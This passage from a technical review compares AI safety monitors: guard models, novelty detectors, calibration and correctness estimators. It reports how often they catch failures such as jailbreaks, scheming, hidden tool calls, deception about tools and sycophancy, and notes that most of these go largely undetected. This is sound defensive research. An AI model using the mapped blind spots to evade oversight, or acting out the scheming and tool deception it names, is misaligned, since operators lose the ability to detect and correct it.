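The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the safe training conversations vary in each direction. To compute it, Feng and colleagues take the guard's final-layer activations h at the last token and fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the safe conversations. The distance is

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Suppose safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A conversation 10 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 10 if in the second. Distances in these experiments were typically between 50 and 100. Values of this size are normal in high dimensions: an ordinary sample from a Gaussian with 3,600 dimensions has a distance of about 60.

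Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model to predict whole safe conversations, both the user's messages and the assistant's. For a text of T tokens, the usual formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)).

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. A higher perplexity means the text is less like the safe conversations.

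### Adding the scores

Each detector's score goes into a weighted sum with the guard's:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

When both detectors are combined, S_OOD is the average of their normalised scores. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 2 and the guard gives a conversation a score of −5. At a distance of 60, the total is 1 and the conversation passes. At a distance of 75, the total is 2.5 and the system flags the conversation, even though the guard's score is still −5.

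Feng and colleagues chose the largest value of the novelty weight λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They used no unfamiliar data to choose it, which keeps the test on new failures fair. But this also left out harmless unfamiliar conversations, which might have led them to choose a smaller λ. The rule also guarantees that recall on familiar failures can't fall, so the lack of a drop is not evidence for the method.

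### Recall on the unseen failures

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The ensemble uses the highest score from five guards.

| Test set | Guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
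| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
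| Average of the seven unseen | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding both detectors raises average recall on the unseen failures by 7.9 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, which the guard already caught fairly often. The combination catches almost no cases of insecure code or of either kind of tool deception.

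It is uncertain which of the top two methods is better, because the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, with entries dated eight days before the paper, puts Mahalanobis distance alone ahead of the combination, at 46.7% to 46.5%. Nearly all the difference from the paper's results comes from deception about tools, where Mahalanobis distance detects 17.4% of the conversations on the leaderboard and 2.7% in the paper.

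The gain also depends on the threshold. In a separate comparison by Feng and colleagues, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 1.2 points at a 0.5% false positive rate and by 12.2 points at 2%. These thresholds are set using few examples, since 1% of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations is about 22. An operator who needs a very strict threshold will probably benefit less than the main results suggest.

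The guard alone caught 44.1% at a 2% false positive rate. Adding Mahalanobis distance at 1% therefore raises recall about as much as doubling the guard's false positives on familiar traffic.

### Why the signals missed some failures

The ensemble did no better than one guard because its members shared a base model and training data, and their outputs were highly correlated. With Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble did slightly better, reaching 33.5% against 32.0% for one guard. Guards trained on different data might disagree more usefully, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that.

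Perplexity misses failures that occupy only a few tokens because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.5. If the probability of ten tokens drops to 0.01, perplexity rises only from 2.0 to 2.4. If the probability of half the tokens drops to 0.1 instead, perplexity rises to 4.5. Flattery is like the second case because unusual words of praise run through the whole answer, while a deceptive function call is closer to the first, with a few odd tokens among ordinary instructions and code.

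Mahalanobis distance can also miss failures because training a guard to separate two labels does little to preserve other differences between texts. A new failure can therefore land among familiar conversations, even if a reader would find it strange. Feng and colleagues projected the activations of their Qwen2.5 32B guard onto the directions of greatest variation and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell near the line, while insecure code and function calls fell farther away.

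The detector reportedly helped most on the sets far from the line, but this is true only in relative terms. Recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. Distance from the line therefore doesn't explain why the detector missed nearly all the insecure code. One possible reason is that the guard scored that code as so clearly safe that the added distance wasn't enough to flag most of it.

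Although training hides some kinds of novelty, the guard's activations worked better than the pretrained model's. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 44.8% using the guard's last-token activations and 39.4% using the pretrained model's. Averaging the guard's activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, barely better than using no detector. The result depends on the representation, as it does for any density estimate.

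### Larger models and more varied training data

With Qwen2.5, recall rose with model size for both the guard alone and the combinations. The guard alone averaged 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% at 7 billion and 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest guard raised its average to 36.7%, slightly above that of the largest guard, which is about 20 times its size. This size comparison slightly favours the small system because it leaves out the second language model that perplexity requires, but the two models together are still about a tenth the size of the largest guard. The largest guard caught more of the familiar failures, 88.6% against 84.2%.

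Gemma did not follow the same pattern. As the guard grew from 9 to 27 billion parameters, it improved from 38.8% to 40.4%, but its combination with both detectors fell from 45.7% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. The rule for choosing λ may also have given the detectors very little weight, since the 27B combination's recall was close to that of the guard alone on every test set.

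Another way to prepare for new failures is to train on more kinds of known ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven failures to a guard's training data and measuring its recall on the seventh. They compared this guard with a union of six guards, each trained on one of the added failures. The union catches a conversation if any of its guards flags it. If the single guard does much better than the union, learning from varied examples together has probably helped it generalise.

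| Failure left out of training (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

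The single guard clearly beat the union only on scheming and hidden tool calls, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. But the comparison is somewhat harsh on the single guard, because each guard in the union may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so the union could have a false positive rate of up to 6%.

Their figures also support a more favourable view of varied training. Averaged over the unseen failures, the guard trained on the other six caught 51.8%, while the original guard with both detectors added caught 39.2%. Varied training beat the best detector combination on this average in all six base models. Part of its advantage comes from the two similar kinds of tool deception, since training on one helps with the other. Without those two, the averages for Gemma 2 9B are 58.3% for varied training and 54.3% for the detectors, and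 scheming accounts for the whole difference. The detectors did better on jailbreaks, at 70.0% to 61.2%. A developer could use both approaches, but these results don't show how much a detector adds to a guard with varied training.

### The cost on harmless conversations

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

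| Gemma 2 9B monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity gave a gain more than two thirds as large as Mahalanobis distance did, with about a ninth of the false alarms. The stated uncertainty comes from a separate instruction-tuned model, which outputs its confidence that the conversation is acceptable. Stated uncertainty raised almost no false alarms here, but its gain was small, and with Qwen2.5 1.5B it lowered recall by one point.

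Whether Mahalanobis distance is worth adding depends on how much harmless traffic is as unfamiliar as the Swahili set. The guard alone, at a 2% false positive rate, has almost the same recall as the Mahalanobis combination. If it still flags no Swahili at that setting, the combination raises more false alarms once such unfamiliar traffic exceeds about 1% of harmless inputs. With the 20 Swahili examples, this break-even share rises to about 12%.

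Twenty examples can have such a large effect because they add variance in a direction where the safe data had very little. Without them, there is no limit to how much that direction can add to the squared distance. If k of n examples lie far out in that direction, they raise the variance there enough to limit its contribution to about n/k. With 40,000 safe examples and 20 in Swahili, the limit is 2,000, equivalent to a distance of 45.

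The repair also makes the detector less sensitive to harmful Swahili, because it now treats the language as normal. The guard must then catch the harm by itself. It raised no false alarms in Swahili, but that doesn't show it can detect harm there, since a guard that passed every Swahili conversation would also raise none. MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't measure this risk.

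### Novelty as suspicion

MOOD's sum gives the guard the same weight on every input, whereas local weighting would reduce that weight where the guard is less reliable. If a guard's recall fell from 60% to 30% on unfamiliar inputs and its false positive rate rose from 1% to 10%, a flag would add 1.10 to the log-odds of harm instead of 4.09.

When a guard wrongly flags a harmless, unfamiliar message, local weighting weakens the flag, and another member may outvote it, whereas MOOD's sum strengthens the flag. MOOD therefore doesn't test whether novelty helps an ensemble choose between members.

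Its results give a reason for caution about using distance as a measure of reliability. The Gemma 2 9B guard correctly passed every harmless Swahili conversation and wrongly passed every example of insecure code. Both sets were unfamiliar, so a rule that reduced trust based on novelty alone would reduce it for both. To test such a rule properly, researchers would need harmful and harmless examples of each unfamiliar kind, and several guards with different training data.

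### Modelling only safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guard model with T3, a system that learns what safe prompts look like and treats any large departure as potentially harmful. The main version of T3 uses about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction datasets.

T3 embeds each prompt with three different sentence encoders, then calculates four numbers from each embedding. The first two use a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest reference neighbours. "Precision" is whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and "density" is based on how many it falls inside. The other two use a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and "coverage" is whether there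 are any. (Precision and recall here are different from the detection measures with the same names.) A Gaussian mixture or one-class support vector machine then learns which combinations of the 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts.

#### What the false positive figures count

Ganguly and colleagues report FPR@95, which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged when the system catches 95% of harmful ones. However, their figures appear to show the share of harmful prompts missed when the system flags 5% of safe ones. One test used 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts and gave a rate of 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. Another used 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts and gave 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250.

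Under this reading, they convert directly into recall at a 5% false positive rate. The table compares the version with the support vector machine to the best other system on each test set.

| Test set | T3 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 98.0% | 48.3% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 96.5% | 89.4% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 82.8% | 85.9% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 82.7% | 33.5% |
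| JailbreakBench | 54.6% | 33.1% |
| HarmBench | 41.5% | 64.0% |
| XSTest | 12.4% | 26.2% |

T3 does very well on some of these sets without training on any harmful examples, but on XSTest it catches little more than the 5% that random flagging would. The comparison is also unfair to guards that return only a verdict, because they have no score to adjust and several are recorded as missing every harmful prompt.

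The safe and harmful prompts usually came from different datasets, so T3 could score well by recognising a prompt's source or style. Fomin found the same shortcut in his probes. In a test on WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including those labelled harmless. On HH-RLHF, where the safe and harmful texts were alternative answers from the same source, no method did much better than chance. They attribute this to toxic material in the supposedly safe answers, which were also nearly identical to the rejected ones.

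Simple distance did badly on direct requests for harm. Mahalanobis distance in a sentence embedding had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, so the harmful requests were usually closer to the centre of the safe data than other safe prompts were, possibly because a short, plain request for something dangerous is still an ordinary English sentence.

#### Dependence on the test batch

T3's recall and coverage features depend on the other prompts in the test batch. Suppose a harmful prompt lies 0.5 from the nearest safe reference prompt, and the ball around it extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch. In a batch full of similar attacks, that neighbour may be only 0.2 away, so the ball contains no safe reference prompts and the harmful prompt looks abnormal. Among ordinary traffic, the neighbour may be 0.6 away, so the ball includes the safe reference prompt and the same attack looks more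 normal.

When Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 with only precision and density, which don't use the batch, it missed 22.5% of offensive texts on OffensEval and 34.9% of harmful prompts on XSafety, a multilingual benchmark. With all four features, it missed 0.1% and 1.1%. An operator who screens prompts one at a time, or sees attacks only occasionally, may not benefit from the two stronger features, which use the batch.

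The results also changed with the encoder. With a 4-billion-parameter embedding model, the support vector version missed 41.1% of harmful texts on OffensEval, compared with 2.0% in the main results.

### Why the results on other languages differ

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 performs almost equally well in more than 14 languages. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, the AUROC of the support vector version ranged from 0.977 to 0.982 across 14 languages. MOOD's experiment measured something different, so this result does not necessarily contradict its finding that an activation-based detector flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation.

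MOOD tested harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language, but T3's multilingual experiment had no separate set of harmless German, Japanese or Hindi prompts. It compared harmful prompts in each language with the same pool of safe prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. If T3 had flagged all German text for being German, its AUROC on harmful German prompts would have been excellent. The results by language therefore give no false positive rates for these languages.

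The comparison is harder still because the detector may have been trained on some of the tested languages. Ganguly and colleagues describe it as trained on English, but the OpenAssistant conversations in its training data are multilingual, and the published settings mention no language filter.

T3 could still be better than MOOD's detector with harmless translations. At least one of T3's encoders is designed for many languages, and such encoders tend to place translations close together. The nearly equal AUROC values slightly support this, because a detector that reacted strongly to language should have found harmful German easier to detect than harmful English. But the English AUROC was already 0.980, which left little room for German to score higher. Running T3 on harmless translations, including MOOD's Swahili set, would settle the question.

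The same problem affects T3's results on specialised subjects. Its AUROC exceeded 0.99 on policy violations in computer code and human resources, but the safe prompts were general instructions. A detector that flagged every question about human resources could score just as well. To measure how often T3 wrongly flags users' questions, the test would need harmless questions on the same subjects.

### Distance to safe and unsafe classes

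A detector can also measure distance to examples of harm. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, do this with the activations that a language model already computes while reading a prompt. At each layer, their method finds the mean activations of safe and unsafe training prompts, called prototypes, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to each. A closer unsafe prototype means a higher probability of harm:

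P(unsafe) = exp(−d_unsafe) / (exp(−d_safe) + exp(−d_unsafe)).

(The published formula omits the minus signs and, as written, would favour the more distant class.) The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' probabilities. The method learns the weights from labelled data, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. The layers thus form a kind of ensemble whose weights are the same for every prompt.

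The probability of harm at each layer depends on the difference between a prompt's distances to the safe and unsafe prototypes, which largely removes the effect of novelty. A prompt at distances of 8 from the safe prototype and 12 from the unsafe one has a 1.8% probability of harm at that layer. So does a prompt at distances of 80 and 84, although it is much less like either class. The method therefore won't flag harmless Swahili merely for being unfamiliar, but it also gives no warning when neither prototype is relevant. Because both classes share one covariance matrix, each layer's boundary between safe and unsafe is flat, as it would be for a linear probe.

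Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the method on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight sets of prompts. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, its average F1 was 90.2, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the best of the other guards. With Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models of similar size, it scored between 86.0 and 88.3, below WildGuard but above the rest. About two thirds of the OLMo 2 version's lead over WildGuard came from one set, ToxicChat. The method wrongly flagged about 1% of benign prompts and added less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process a prompt.

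Seven of the eight test sets came from sources other than the training set, so these results show some ability to generalise across datasets. Unlike MOOD, they don't isolate new types of harm. WildGuardMix contains many kinds of attack, and the underlying chat models had already received safety training, which may have shaped the activations the method uses.

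## Experiments that predict whether a guard model's verdict is correct

Distance from the training data is at best an indirect sign that a verdict may be wrong. Other researchers directly estimate the probability that a verdict is correct, using either the guard's own probabilities or a second model trained on the guard's past correct and incorrect verdicts. Their experiments test these estimates of r_m(x), but none uses them to weight several guards.

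### The guard's own confidence

A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" computes a score for every word it could write next. Researchers rescale the two labels' scores into probabilities that sum to one and take the larger as the guard's confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this confidence for nine guards on 12 benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard, and both models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

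The averages don't show that the better-calibrated guard changes with the dataset. On HarmBench's harmful requests, ECE was 6.3% for WildGuard and 68.1% for Llama Guard. On OpenAI's moderation set, it was 33.8% for WildGuard and 9.0% for Llama Guard. An ensemble that weighted both guards by their stated confidence would be misled by Llama Guard on the first dataset and by WildGuard on the second.

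A guard's calibration also depends on which model wrote the response it is classifying. On responses to jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% when Qwen wrote the responses and 37.3% when Koala did. This may be partly because guards classifying a response are also influenced by the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave an empty response a 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar test with real, safe responses, in which replacing a safe prompt with an unsafe one raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged by 42 percentage points. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for responses, showed no increase.

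A high ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% for WildGuard. That F1 implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If both figures are right, most of the rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. In that case, an operator who sent WildGuard's uncertain verdicts to reviewers would send them many correct ones.

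LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is its log-odds of harm. Its average ECE over seven test sets was 8.8%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. A guard with the lowest average ECE can still be less well calibrated than another on a given kind of input. On the OpenAI set, LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3.

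Some of this calibration error arises because the guard and the dataset define harm differently. A guard that confidently applies its own definition looks overconfident when it is scored against labels based on another. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and its ECE on the OpenAI set was 26.9%. Its low F1 on that set showed that strict mode fits the labels poorly.

ECE can also fail to reflect the errors that most distort a weighted vote. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their log losses are 1.69 and 0.50. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the guard gave to the correct label, so a few wrong verdicts at extreme confidence raise it sharply. A guard that always answered 50% would have a log loss of 0.69, less than half of Llama Guard 4's. Under the log-odds rule, such verdicts could outvote every other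 member of the ensemble.

### Recalibration and new data

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two labels, this divides the log-odds by T. Developers choose T using labelled examples, and a value above one lowers confidence.

*Safety-Flag* tests temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models used as moderators. Fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Each temperature was fitted on half of the items and tested on the other half. Both halves came from the same seven benchmarks, so similar reductions can be expected when new traffic resembles the labelled data.

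The experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to deployment conditions because they fitted each guard's temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. Average ECE for the six prompt guards fell from about 16% to 11% on XSTest, but barely changed on the six other prompt sets, going from 22.0% to 22.1%. The method helped slightly more on responses, where the average for nine guards fell from 21.3% to 19.8%, although MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them, got worse.

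Studies of images found the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and applied it to cloudy ones. One model's ECE barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.403. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applied temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays to another. ECE did not improve consistently, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers because the fitted temperatures were below one.

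Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It measures the probabilities a guard assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" when the input is a single space, and divides the guard's later probabilities by them. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it then gives a prompt an 80% probability of being safe, the method divides 0.80 by 0.905 and 0.20 by 0.095, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes the prompt 70% likely to be unsafe. The correction can reverse a verdict, which temperature scaling can't do. Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it worsened calibration for seven of nine guards.

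Developers can also train a guard to report lower confidence where it is unreliable. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and the log of an AI agent's actions. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one unfamiliar format. Their training compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other versions. If the guard gives the correct label probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30 on three versions, the target for the first is 0.45, the average of the other two, and training penalises the guard for its confidence of 0.95. The other versions serve as the neighbours in a local record of the guard's reliability.

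On three benchmarks with new formats, the trained guard's ECE was 35 points lower than that of the Qwen3Guard model it started from. Its F1 was also 45 points higher, and making fewer confident errors lowers ECE even if the guard's confidence doesn't change. On ordinary prompts and responses, where F1 stayed about the same, ECE changed by only 0.04 points.

### Risk and coverage

A confidence score that is inaccurate as a probability may still rank verdicts well enough for an operator to decide which to accept automatically and which to send to a reviewer. Coverage is the share of verdicts the system accepts, and risk is the share of those that are wrong.

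Suppose a guard gives ten verdicts, and the operator sorts them by score and accepts them from the top. The fifth, eighth and tenth verdicts are wrong.

| Verdicts accepted | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last verdict added | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Risk | 0% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

If the operator limits risk to 10%, they can accept four verdicts, a coverage of 40%. With a 15% limit, coverage is 70%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks, here 0.13. A score that sorted the verdicts randomly would have an expected AURC of 0.30, which is the guard's overall error rate. A score that put all three errors last would have an AURC of 0.06.

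A better-calibrated guard model can be worse at ranking its verdicts by how likely they are to be correct. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B had a lower expected calibration error than Gemma-2-9B (0.127 versus 0.168). But keeping only the most confident half of each model's verdicts cut Gemma's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, and OLMo's only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve OLMo's ranking because it doesn't change the order of the verdicts.

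Temperature scaling changes the result when an ensemble combines several models' verdicts. *Safety-Flag* fits a temperature of 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A verdict with 99% confidence has log-odds of 4.60 from either model. Dividing by the temperature reduces this to 1.70 for OLMo and 0.51 for Llama, so OLMo's vote counts more than three times as much.

In the same tests, the dedicated guards' confidence separated their correct verdicts from their wrong ones fairly well. AURC was 0.069 for WildGuard, 0.083 for Aegis, 0.094 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.174 for ShieldGemma. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with some of the benchmarks.

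### A second model that judges the verdict

Many commercial guards return only a verdict, so there is no confidence to use. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, train a separate estimator for this case. It receives the input x and the guard's verdict ŷ and estimates

c(x, ŷ) = P(the verdict ŷ is correct | x, ŷ).

Privacy restrictions motivated the researchers, who work at Microsoft. Some customers don't let anyone read their traffic, so the operator can see the guard's verdicts but can't label the inputs to check them.

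The researchers tested three open guards (Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B) and treated them as if only their verdicts were visible. The 13 datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents or emails, attempts to extract information, and harmless prompts. They ran every input through each guard and recorded whether the verdict matched the label. They then held out each dataset in turn, as Fomin did with his probes, and built the estimator from the other 12.

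There are three kinds of estimator. The first is GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model given instructions and ten labelled examples of right and wrong verdicts. The second is a small neural network that takes an embedding of the input together with the verdict. The third is a group of fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, of which Phi-4 did best.

The baseline is to trust every verdict, so its accuracy equals the guard's. The table compares this with each estimator's accuracy in judging whether a verdict was correct, averaged over the 13 held-out datasets. The range for GPT-5.4 covers three ways of choosing its instructions and examples.

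| Guard | Trust every verdict | GPT-5.4 | Embedding network | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 82–84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 76–79% | 71% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 81–83% | 70% | 76% |

The best GPT-5.4 version gained 26 points for Granite, 11 for Qwen3Guard and 14 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The gains were uneven across the 13 datasets. For Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 beat the baseline on only six to eight of them, depending on the version. Another fine-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly worse than trusting every verdict from Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard.

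#### Good order, poor probabilities

GPT-5.4 returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so the probability tests cover the other two families. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.206, for Phi-4 judging gpt-oss-safeguard. The paper describes three recalibration methods but gives results only for the raw probabilities.

The scores were more reliable for ranking verdicts. For the same pair, the AUROC for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones was 0.78, and accuracy was about 37 points higher in the highest-scoring fifth of verdicts than in the lowest. The best estimator for each guard reduced AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. The system could accept 23.8% to 36.1% of verdicts at a risk of 10%, and 37.5% to 52.0% at a risk of 15%.

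These coverage figures are probably optimistic because the cut-offs that give exactly 10% or 15% risk come from the test labels. An operator has to fix a cut-off in advance and may get a different risk on new traffic. The curves also pool all 13 datasets, and the seven largest supply about 90% of the inputs.

AUROC has a different problem on datasets that contain only attacks, such as AdvBench. Every flag is right and every pass is wrong, so an estimator can get a perfect AUROC by scoring every flag above every pass, without reading the input. The guards' error rates make this shortcut more likely, since the guards wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless inputs but missed 46% to 59% of attacks. A useful baseline would have given each guard's flags one fixed score and its passes another. The researchers also had the guards' own probabilities but didn't compare them with the estimators, so the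 experiment doesn't show whether a second model is worth using when those probabilities are available.

Hiding the input from the estimator as well removes most of the benefit. For customers who don't let even a model read their text, Faulkner and colleagues replaced the embedding with a noisy string of ones and zeros derived from it. At a risk of 10%, the system could accept 14.4% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other guards'.

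#### Why weights need probabilities

An estimator can rank verdicts perfectly by reliability and still give an ensemble the wrong weights. Suppose it scores verdicts that are right 80% of the time at 0.99, and verdicts that are right 60% of the time at 0.95. An operator who accepts only the higher-scoring group gets the better verdicts, but both scores overstate accuracy, so ensemble weights based on them would be wrong.

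Suppose guard A flags an input with a score of 0.99, while B and C pass it with scores of 0.95 each. Under the log-odds rule, A's weight is 4.60 and the other two total 5.89, so the input passes. With the true accuracies, A's weight is 1.39 and the others total 0.81, so the ensemble should flag it. The inflated scores make A's weight too small relative to those of B and C, which lets the two less accurate guards outvote A.

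### Judging the verdict or judging the input

GPT-5.4 may not have learned anything about the guards. It could label each input itself, then answer "correct" if its label matched the guard's and "incorrect" otherwise. With two possible labels, its answer would be right exactly when its own label was right, so its score as an estimator would equal its accuracy as a guard, regardless of which guard it judged.

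The results come close to this pattern. The guards' accuracy varies by 11 points, but the best GPT-5.4 results are 84%, 79% and 83%. If GPT-5.4's accuracy were fixed, Granite's lower baseline would be enough to explain its larger gain. The match isn't exact, and the ten examples differed between guards, so GPT-5.4 may also have learned something about each guard's weaknesses. Faulkner and colleagues never tested GPT-5.4 as a guard in its own right. A simple test would be to show it the same examples with safety labels but without the verdicts, and compare its accuracy with the figures above.

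The missing test matters because any estimator of this kind can be turned into a guard. If the operator reverses every Granite verdict that GPT-5.4 labels wrong, the resulting verdicts are correct 84% of the time, which is GPT-5.4's accuracy in judging Granite's verdicts. If GPT-5.4 reaches the same accuracy without seeing Granite's verdict, the operator could drop Granite.

Theory also gives a reason to expect relabelling. A fixed guard always returns the same verdict for the same text, so the verdict adds no information for an ideal estimator that reads the whole text. The ideal c(x, ŷ) is the probability that the text is harmful if the guard flags it, and the probability that the text is safe if the guard passes it. The verdict helps only because real estimators are imperfect. A small estimator can gain a lot from a large guard's verdict if it has learned that the guard detects malicious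 code well, while a large estimator probably gains little from the verdict of a 2-billion-parameter guard.

### Weighting three guards by their correctness scores

Faulkner and colleagues trained a separate estimator for each guard but didn't combine the guards. The obvious way to combine them would be to put the three scores into the log-odds rule. Suppose A flags an input with a score of 0.85, while B and C pass it with scores of 0.65 and 0.60. A's weight is 1.73, B's is 0.62 and C's is 0.41. The total is 0.71 in favour of flagging, or a 67% probability of harm, whereas a majority vote would pass the input.

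The verdict depends on A's score being roughly right. If A's flag were correct only 65% of the time, the total would be −0.41 and the input would pass. The best estimator in the experiment has an average calibration error of about 20 points, which is enough to change the verdict in this way.

Each score also includes the base rate of harm, so adding three scores counts it three times. This makes no difference when half of all inputs are unsafe. Otherwise the ensemble has to subtract the log-odds of the base rate twice from the total.

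A deeper problem arises if the estimators only relabel the input. Suppose all three assign an input a 0.7 probability of being unsafe. A guard that flags the input gets a score of 0.7 and adds 0.85 to the log-odds of harm. A guard that passes it gets a score of 0.3, which gives its vote a weight of −0.85. Because that vote is for safe, the negative weight also adds 0.85 to the log-odds of harm. The total is 2.54 however the guards vote, so the ensemble always returns the estimators' verdict, with 93% confidence instead of 70%.

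Real estimators would fall between these cases. In the first example, scores of 0.85 for A's flag and 0.65 for B's pass imply opposite labels for the same input, which can happen only if the estimators have drawn different information from the two guards. An experiment on this weighting should therefore include both the estimator's own label and an equal-weight vote as baselines. If the weighted ensemble is no more accurate than the estimator's label, running the guards adds expense without improving accuracy.

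### Abstaining and weighting

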